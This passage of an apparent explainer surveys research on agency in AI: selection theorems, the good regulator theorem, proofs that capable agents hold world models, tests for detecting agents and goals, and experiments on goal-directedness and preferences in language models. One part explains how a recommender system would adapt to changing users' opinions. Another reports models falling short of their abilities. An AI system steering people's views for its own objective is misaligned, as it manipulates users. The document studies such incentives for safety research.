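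The prediction also depends on how long selection has been going on. If a million gamblers stake everything on separate coins for 20 bets, about 37 of them will have any money left, but as a group they will have about 38 times what they started with. A million Kelly gamblers will have about 2.2 times what they started with. After 40 bets, the chance that any of the gamblers who stake everything still has money is about one in 750.

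### Optima that selection can find

Most selection theorems describe the best possible agent, but evolution and training produce only designs they can reach. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth expected the most important future results to concern optima that are broad and robust. An optimum is broad if small changes to the design, such as mutations or adjustments to a network's weights, barely reduce performance, and robust if the same is true of small lasting changes to the environment. Evolution can't reach a design, however good, if everything close to it fails. Selection also works from a limited sample of environments, which should favour designs that tolerate some variation.

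Broad optima might explain why organisms are modular, that is, made of parts with relatively few connections between them. Biologists can replace a bacterium's receptors so that it follows a different chemical, or alter a fly's genes so that legs grow where its antennae should be, and the rest of the organism still works. Wentworth argues that if many genes affect only the inside of an organ, and the organ affects the rest of the body in only a few ways, then many mutations will leave those effects unchanged. Many slight variations on a modular design will therefore work too.

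Wentworth also offered a mathematical version, which seems to be wrong. Near a peak, changing two parameters by x and y lowers performance by roughly ½x² + ½y² + cxy, where c measures how strongly the parameters interact. He argued that the peak is broadest when c is zero. But the area within which the loss stays below a given limit is proportional to 1/√(1 − c²), so it is about 1.67 times as large at c = 0.8 as at c = 0. The interaction stretches the round peak into a ridge, along which a change in one parameter compensates for a change in the other. When a reader questioned the measure, Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible" he had made a sign error.

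The informal argument still holds despite this mistake, and Wentworth cites simulations in which modular designs evolved when the goals varied in a modular way. Charlie Steiner, another reader, suggested nearly the opposite explanation for animal bodies, that modules might be useful because they let a small mutation make a big change, such as an extra body segment, without disaster. Wentworth knew of no general theorem that would decide the matter.

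### What a good regulator has to know

Theorems about world models have a precursor in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Wentworth says in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the 1970 paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper.

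Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the state of a system and takes an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible without needless complexity, which in practice means randomness. Conant and Ashby proved that such a regulator always takes the same action in the same state, and they counted its list of actions, one for each state, as a model of the system. But the list may contain the same action for every state, as Richens and colleagues point out, so a regulator that ignores the system could count as a model of it.

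Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025) removes two restrictions by allowing the regulator to see only part of the situation and allowing chance to affect the outcome. Suppose a controller decides whether to heat a greenhouse after receiving one of three forecasts. "Clear" and "still" both mean an 80 per cent chance of frost, and "cloudy" means 10 per cent. Harwood proves that a good regulator must respond to "clear" and "still" in the same way, because they imply the same probabilities for the weather. It therefore behaves as if it calculated the chance of frost and acted on that alone.

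Part of the proof uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Suppose that after a given forecast, one action leaves the greenhouse warm 90 per cent of the time and another leaves it warm 10 per cent of the time. Either action alone gives an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If the controller chooses between them by a fair coin toss, the greenhouse is warm half the time and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Mixing two different distributions always gives a higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so a regulator that randomises between actions with different results could do better by sticking to one.

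By this standard, a controller that reliably freezes the tomatoes does as well as one that reliably keeps them warm. One of Harwood's readers objected that low entropy doesn't specify what the outcome should be, and that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. Harwood agrees that the theorem is a toy and says that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal but not sufficient. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) likewise mentions many agents from artificial life research that seem to do their tasks without an internal model.

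### A world model in an agent's choices

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that even very general intelligence could do without representations of the world, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that idea mathematically by asking what an agent must know if, unlike a thermostat, it can achieve many different goals in the same environment.

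The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For a robot that has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, n is 3.

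The agent's policy gives an action for every combination of goal and history, with no randomness. Its failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent on every goal up to depth n. For example, if the best agent achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time.

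Theorem 1 is that anyone who knows the policy can calculate an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

provided n is greater than 1. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/9), or about 0.24, when n is 11. When n is 101, it is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best agent (δ = 0.9) still limits the error to about 0.22 at a depth of 101, and greater depth would reduce it further. Rare events are harder to pin down. If P is 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 guarantees an error of at most 0.005, which is nearly five times P itself.

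The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot can push a stiff door that opens 70 per cent of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this figure gives it goals to meet. Each goal sets a number r and can be met in either of two ways. The robot can press a red button and then push the door ten times with at most r openings, or press a blue button and then do the same with more than r openings. Pressing a button only commits the robot to that half of the goal. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it does best to choose the likelier half.

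| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

As the observer raises r, the best possible robot switches from blue to red at 7. This is the median number of openings in ten pushes, so the observer estimates that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must also switch at 7. If it pressed red at r = 6, it would succeed 35 per cent of the time, but it needs at least 90 per cent of the best possible robot's 65 per cent. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less precise. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

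Each push adds two sub-goals (push the door, then get the right result) and the button adds one, so a goal with N pushes has depth 2N + 1. In terms of N, the bound is √(P(1 − P)/N) divided by √(1 − δ). The numerator is the standard error for someone who pushes the door N times and counts the openings. Observers can therefore learn about as much from a capable agent's choices as from running the experiment themselves.

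Unlike Savage's theorem, this theorem doesn't assume that the agent has coherent preferences. Savage's theorem could be used to attribute beliefs and utilities even to a policy that acts at random. Those beliefs need not match the real environment, whereas the estimates that Richens and colleagues extract must be close to the true probabilities. They also have a version for an agent that is competent only by the standard of its own beliefs, where the same procedure recovers those beliefs, whether or not they are true.

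The assumption of competence is stronger than it looks. The proof needs only a small set of goals, but they test the agent's knowledge of the probabilities the observer wants. One such goal is to make a door open at most six times in ten, which few agents need to do. An agent could be very good at cleaning kitchens and do badly on these goals, and the theorem would not apply to it.

### Short horizons and imperfect agents

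An agent that cares only about the next step needs to know very little. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time and pulling opens it 20 per cent of the time. A robot that wants the door open at the next step will push. It would also push if the figures were 51 and 50 per cent, or 3 and 2 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the next state, no useful bound on any single transition probability can be derived from its policy. World models become necessary only when goals have several steps, which also explains why Conant and Ashby's one-step regulator can ignore its system.

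Real agents don't have a guaranteed success rate on every goal, and neither did the one that Richens and colleagues trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from a record of random behaviour, and a longer record made it competent at deeper goals. But it failed completely on some goals at every depth, however much training it had. This makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. Over ten retrainings with different records, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate was at most 0.04.

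This is encouraging, though 20 states is a very small world. The result also suggests that the original condition was too strong by Wentworth's standard for descriptive theorems, since the first agent anyone tested didn't meet it. A theorem about average performance would cover more existing agents.

Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves such a theorem for agents that may choose at random. Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (February 2026) also allows random choices, but keeps the requirement that the agent do well on every goal in a set. Cifuentes has to assume a failure rate below one half. In the door example, a robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed half the time on every goal, whatever the door's true probability, so its choices would reveal nothing about that probability.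 For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, his bound is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime, where a method that uses random numbers can rely on simpler mathematics than an efficient one that doesn't.

Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between just two sequences of results are enough. The goals in the original proof combine all possible sequences, of which there are 1,024 for ten pushes. With the two-sequence goals, the error for agents that don't randomise falls in proportion to (log n)/n.

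Both papers extend the results to agents that see only part of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. As Nayebi notes, the goals in Cifuentes's version still concern things the agent can fully observe. Nayebi's version drops this restriction too, and shows that an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot facing a closed door has to bet on whether a push will open it. If the robot earlier saw someone unlock the door, a push will work 80 per cent of the time, and if it saw someone lock the door, 20 per cent. Without memory, the robot must bet the same way in both cases, so it wins half its bets on average instead of 80 per cent, and loses 37.5 per cent of the success available. If a fifth of its tasks are like this, its average failure rate can't be below 7.5 per cent, so any agent with a lower rate must be keeping track of the lock.

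A bet on whether the door will open shows only whether the agent's estimate is above or below one half. Nayebi recovers the estimate itself by making the agent choose between betting on the door and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof similarly measures a utility by comparing an outcome with gambles. With ten lotteries, at 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 95, an agent that gives the door a 70 per cent chance of opening will prefer betting on the door to seven of them. If the average failure rate over these choices is 1 per cent, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.15.

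What an agent must know also depends on the kind of flexibility it has. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. As Richens and colleagues explain, this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging environment. For example, if a lamp and a light sensor always switch on in the same time step, an agent can plan perfectly by knowing that the two go together. Which one causes the other matters only if someone covers the sensor or breaks the lamp.

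### Whether the model has to be a part of the agent

The robot with the buttons could be just a card with eleven rows, one for each value of r from 0 to 10, with "blue" written on the rows up to 6 and "red" on the rest. The figure of 70 per cent isn't written on the card, but an observer could recover it from where "blue" changes to "red". Somebody, or some process, had to know about the door to fill in the card correctly, but using the card after that requires no model or planning.

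Richens and colleagues claim that the policy contains all the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Harwood says that his own theorem and its predecessors concern only what a regulator does in response to its inputs, so they restrict its internal structure only by ruling out structures that would behave differently. Nayebi's theorems come closer to restricting structure itself, because they require an agent's memory to preserve certain distinctions. When tasks fall into separate groups, for instance, he derives what he calls informational modularity, which means only that the memory preserves the distinctions each group needs. A single store with no separate modules could preserve all of them.

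Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem, an improvement on Conant and Ashby's theorem, does produce an explicit model. A regulator receives some data now and learns only later what it has to optimise, and anything it remembers must pass through a component of limited capacity. Under certain conditions, the best content for that component is equivalent to the probability of each state of the system given the data. However, the theorem assumes that the regulator has this separate component, so a different argument would have to show that an agent has one.

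In 2019, Scott Garrabrant called for that argument by asking whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. This question is now known as the agent-structure problem, and Wentworth developed it further in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) describes a seven-person team's attempt to make the problem precise. The team's working definition of agent structure has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to pick the preferred result. The team says it isn't trying to design a perfect agent.

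The obvious counterexample is a lookup table, a larger version of the card, which gives an action for every possible sequence of observations. For any agent that runs for a limited time, a table exists that behaves in exactly the same way, so behaviour alone can never prove that a system has agent structure. But with two possible observations at each step, a table needs about a million rows to cover all the sequences of 20 steps, and about 10^30 for 100 steps. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that even the most efficient encoding of a table grows with the number of entries, so with enough entries a program that computes the actions will be shorter.

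Altair therefore proposes to consider only policies below a certain length. A short program that does as well as a huge table must have compressed the table somehow, and Altair hopes that the compression looks like an agent. Ideally, one could calculate a minimum amount of agent structure from a system's length, its running time and how close its performance came to the ideal. The environments would also have to be varied, because in a maze without loops, a robot that keeps its hand on the left wall will always reach the exit without planning or modeling anything.

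Wentworth argues informally that we should expect planning in particular. A selection process can fix some choices in advance, but those choices have to suit every situation the system will meet. A delivery company could store the best route between every two addresses, but it can't store the best response to every combination of closed roads. A system that works out its route when it learns which roads are closed will do better, so selection should favour systems that search for solutions. The argument shows why a fixed list of actions would fail, but it doesn't rule out a large collection of rules of thumb that handles most closures quite well.

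Altair says the team doesn't yet have even a conjecture, because nobody has defined "agent structure" precisely enough for a statement about it to be true or false. He would be equally pleased by a disproof, meaning a compact policy that performs well everywhere without agent structure. Trained neural networks may be something in between. A post from March 2026, listed on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page, describes language models as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. Researchers have to probe a particular network's internals to find out whether it stores its world model in one place, because its choices would be the same either way.

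## Methods for finding an agent and its goal in a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett advised treating a system as an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. For the network in AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go, the agent description is more useful. "It wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal, whereas a mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

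Researchers have turned this advice into three formal tests. Each requires different information from the observer, and they can give different results even for a thermostat.

### Two explanations of the same path

An observer can follow Dennett's advice using Bayes' rule, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do in *Agents and Devices*. A device explanation is a rule that turns inputs into actions, such as "turn right when there is a wall ahead". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some rate of mistakes. The observer starts with even odds between the two. Let G be the average probability of the system's actual actions under the agent explanations, and D the same average under the device explanations. Then

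probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and to its last move, which still allows more than 10^14 different rules.

Suppose the object moves right ten times through empty cells, and each move is the single best way to reach the magenta balloon and a bad way to reach the others. Under the device explanations, each move to the right makes the next one more probable. The probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, and their product over ten moves is 1/286. For an agent that wants the magenta balloon, the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with a product of 1/11. Since magenta is one of four possible goals, G is about 1/44. The odds that the object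 is an agent are therefore 286 to 44, a probability of about 87 per cent.

Longer paths gave clearer results. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 100 million to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the odds favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because even an inefficient route to a place so hard to reach is unlikely to be an accident. Both explanations fitted a hundred random moves badly, and the odds favoured a device by about 12 to 1.

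On another path, the object headed for one balloon and then turned toward the green one. The odds favored the device explanation by about a trillion to 1 if the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, but favored the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to 1 if the observer allowed occasional changes. The result depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered.

Including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does with its environments, might avoid such choices, but the distinction between agents and devices would fade with enough data. A program can contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, with a description that is longer by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters once there is enough data. Orseau and colleagues mention penalising slow programs as a remedy, but this can penalise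 device explanations so heavily that everything looks like an agent. They suggest a further penalty on goals to compensate.

### What the mouse does when the cheese moves

A clockwork toy that can only roll to the right would probably count as an agent on the ten-move test if a balloon happened to be in front of it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Discovering Agents*, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

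Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both.

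| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism that determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mouse must be able to learn when a mechanism has changed, for instance through many practice runs. The procedure for finding decisions and goals is as follows.

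1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms, change one and see whether the other responds. Repeating this for every pair shows that the mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
2. Find out which of these things the mouse values for its own sake. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing else in the model, so there is no further effect that could explain the mouse's interest in it.
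3. Check that the mouse adapts because of what its choice achieves. If the experimenter disconnects the choice from the mouse's position, the choice no longer makes any difference, and the mouse stops adapting to where the cheese is.
4. Label the choice a decision, because its mechanism responds in this way, and label getting the cheese a utility, because that is what the mechanism responds to. The mouse's position is neither.

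Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct labels under five assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change the experimenter makes. They also assume that separate agents have separate utilities. When a human and a robot share one utility, the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. They count the training process as an agent because training in a different world would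 produce a different policy, but they usually don't count the finished policy because it no longer changes. A language model is a less clear case, since a user can tell it that the world has changed and it may act differently without retraining.

The test has already exposed a mistake in a safety argument. Tom Everitt and other researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and argued that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people, as one would expect of a system that was trying to change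 them.

### A score instead of a verdict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that gives a score instead of a yes or no. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function. To allow for incompetent agents, the test uses the most random policy that achieves each possible average utility. The score is the predictive accuracy of the policy that predicts best, minus that of random guessing.

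In one example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the mouse wanting cheese gives "towards" a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's moves are related to the cheese by accident.

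If the observer doesn't know the utility function, a computer can search for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method with known and unknown utility functions in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. With a goal one square long, the best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When they extended the goal to three squares, which made it easier to reach, the score fell to 16.8. The search for an unknown goal gave 34.3 and 33.6 for the same two cases. This score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted. The search is imperfect, since in the first case it failed to find a utility function that scored at least as high as the true one.

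The score also depends on which variables the observer considers. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, just as Shah's robot perfectly maximises the utility of twitching. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model by the text it produces would not be very informative. The observer instead has to name something in the world that the text might be meant to affect. If the system is pursuing something the observer didn't think to measure, the score may be misleadingly low.

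An observer can look for signs of a system's long-term goals in the near future. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's.

They also criticise the earlier causal test because it depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with those labels but not in an equivalent model without them. Their own score avoids this problem, but it covers only situations in which the observer has watched the system, and a utility function that predicts well there may fail elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues deliberately change the situation in their experiments, which can expose such a failure.

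| Test | What the observer has to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of the system's inputs and actions, a model of its environment, and lists of possible goals and mechanical rules, with weights | A probability that the system is an agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | A set of variables and their mechanisms, and a way to change each one and let the system learn of the change | Which variables are decisions and which are utilities |
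| MacDermott and colleagues | The variables that might be decisions, a utility function or the variables it might depend on, and a way to run other policies in the environment | A score of 0 or more |

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Every row of the table includes something the observer has to choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself does not settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

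"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr to show that the boundary of an agent can be drawn in different places. When a person explores a room with a stick, the stick can be counted as part of the person or part of the room. Whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables are in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues had already said of their own test. If a causal model of a mouse seeking cheese left out the cheese, the test would label the mouse's position as its goal. Goals also depend on interpretation, since a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be said to want the room at 20 degrees, and a rock can be said to want to convince everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as adapting. A fixed table of responses adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the table itself has to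 change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Still, their examples seem enough to show that the question "Is this an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies what counts as the system, its actions and its possible goals.

The tests keep most of their usefulness even though their results depend on the experimenter's choice of variables. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but we can still measure it. Once the experimenter has fixed the variables, they can observe whether the mouse turns left when the cheese moves.

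Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because some frames lead to false predictions. In one common training method, a component called the actor picks actions using reward predictions from another component, the critic. Kenton and colleagues show that one can model this system as two agents with different goals or, in less detail, as one agent that seeks reward. Both descriptions are accurate. But if one models the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism, the usual analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

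The argument does weaken the hope for a detector that could find the agents in a model of every cell in a squirrel or every weight in a network. All three tests require someone to divide the system into variables first, so MacDermott's problem of identifying agents in an unlabelled world remains mostly unsolved.

### Many goals in one small network

According to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in 2022, a system may not have a single goal for an observer to find. On their account, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. A child who enjoys juice becomes more likely to reach for it when it is in sight, and may later learn to go to the kitchen for it. Pope and Turner call the resulting set of influences on behaviour a shard. An adult or a trained network would have many shards, and its behaviour would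 depend on which ones the situation activated. The theory is informal and hard to refute, since one can always posit another shard to explain a surprising action.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and other colleagues then looked inside a small network for goals that depend on the situation. Earlier researchers had trained the network to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze.

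Turner and colleagues found eleven channels, which are grids of internal values laid out roughly like the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly redirect the network towards a place of their choosing by editing these values. This is good evidence that the network used the channels to decide where to go, and did not merely represent the cheese's location. The control was only partial, apparently because the network stored the location in several places. The training had also made "find the cheese" and "go to the corner" almost indistinguishable, so this one network provides little evidence about how often training produces several goals.

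### Language models on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a wrong turn is weak evidence that a system lacks a goal, because the system may be bad at finding the way. They saw such mistakes in early trials, where the agent couldn't see the parts of a grid it hadn't yet visited. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a leading model at the time, also backtracked needlessly and returned to known dead ends.

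Everitt and colleagues tried to separate motivation from ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested how well a model did each part of a task separately, used the results to estimate how well it could do the whole task, and compared that estimate with its actual performance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it must first measure. It might measure accurately when that is its only job and choose the right blocks when given the heights, but measure carelessly when it has to do the whole task. In that case, its low tower isn't due to a lack of ability.

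Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of what their abilities allowed. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts reduced it only moderately. The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may behave differently. Arghal and colleagues note that the measure is distinct from performance. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, a low score could mean that the model was careless or that it was pursuing something else.

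For their main study, Arghal and colleagues removed the fog and showed GPT-OSS-20B the whole grid as text. The model moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, with ten grids of each type and ten attempts at each grid. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Wall density had a larger effect, with every move optimal on open grids but only 66.6 per cent optimal in the mazes.

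The model did equally well, within statistical error, when the experimenters mirrored or rotated a grid or swapped the start with the goal. It was therefore heading for the goal wherever that was, rather than following a habit such as moving up and to the right. It also took intermediate steps toward a goal, fetching a key and opening a door in all 100 attempts.

The model pursued the goal less consistently when the key was useless. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.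 A shard theorist could describe this as a second goal that the sight of a key activates, although an association might have the same effect without being a goal.

### From a decoded location to a goal

The same study used probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal values. A probe took the model's values from just before it began to reason, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 by 11 grids, it classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. A simpler probe, limited to weighted sums of the values, classified 39.1 per cent correctly, so the information seems to be present in a complicated form.

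The decoded maps were blurred, as the probe tended to label several squares around the true goal as the goal. But when Arghal and colleagues took only the most probable square, it was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, but the model's next move became easier to decode. A second type of probe predicted that move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

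If the model's map is slightly wrong, a bad move might be a sensible step towards the wrong square. Arghal and colleagues tested this by working out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map.

The second figure is suggestive, but it needs a comparison. There are only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so many of the model's mistakes would also count as optimal on a map with the goal in a random place. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to choosing a single square from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. This is partly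 automatic, since each extra candidate adds another way for a move to count as optimal.

A direct test is to change the model's internal values and see whether it goes somewhere else. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, then copied its internal values into a run on the original grid. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the values in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing the values at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, and replacing them just before the answer is close to replacing its decision, so neither result shows that the model uses the map the probes found to choose its moves. The maze network passed a test of this kind, at least in part, but GPT-OSS-20B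 has not yet.

Even if the model used the map to steer, the map would not be a goal. Someone who is afraid of a dog keeps track of where it is, and a probe that read the dog's position from their brain would not reveal whether they wanted to reach it or avoid it. In these experiments, the prompt told the model to go to the marked square, and any system that followed the instruction would need to know where the square was. To find the goal, researchers would have to identify what makes the model approach that square rather than another, and show that changing it changes where the model goes on many different grids. They would also need to know whether it persists under a new prompt, because a goal that lasts only as long as an instruction differs from one that training has left in the network.

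## Experiments on the preferences of language models

In the grid experiments, researchers gave a language model its goal in the prompt. Other researchers leave the goal out and ask models to choose between outcomes, to see whether a utility function fits their choices. If one does, the standard model of an ideal agent would describe some existing AI systems fairly well. In most of this research, "the model prefers X to Y" means only that it chooses X more often than Y when asked.

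### Fitting a utility function to answers

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., February 2025) reported that the choices of large models fit a utility function surprisingly well. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

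A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns a distance into a probability: 50 per cent at 0, 84 per cent at 1 and 98 per cent at 2. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices, and the researchers check how well they predict other choices.

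Suppose a model chooses a new library for a town over a new bus shelter 90 per cent of the time, and the bus shelter over no change 80 per cent of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1. If we set the mean utility of no change to 0, the bus shelter has a mean utility of 0.84 and the library 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The model should then choose the library over no change 98 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, these utilities do not fit its choices.

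As models got larger, the fit improved and preference cycles, like the one in the pizza example, became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. A forced choice cannot distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's preferential gaps, since a model with either may pick each outcome half the time.

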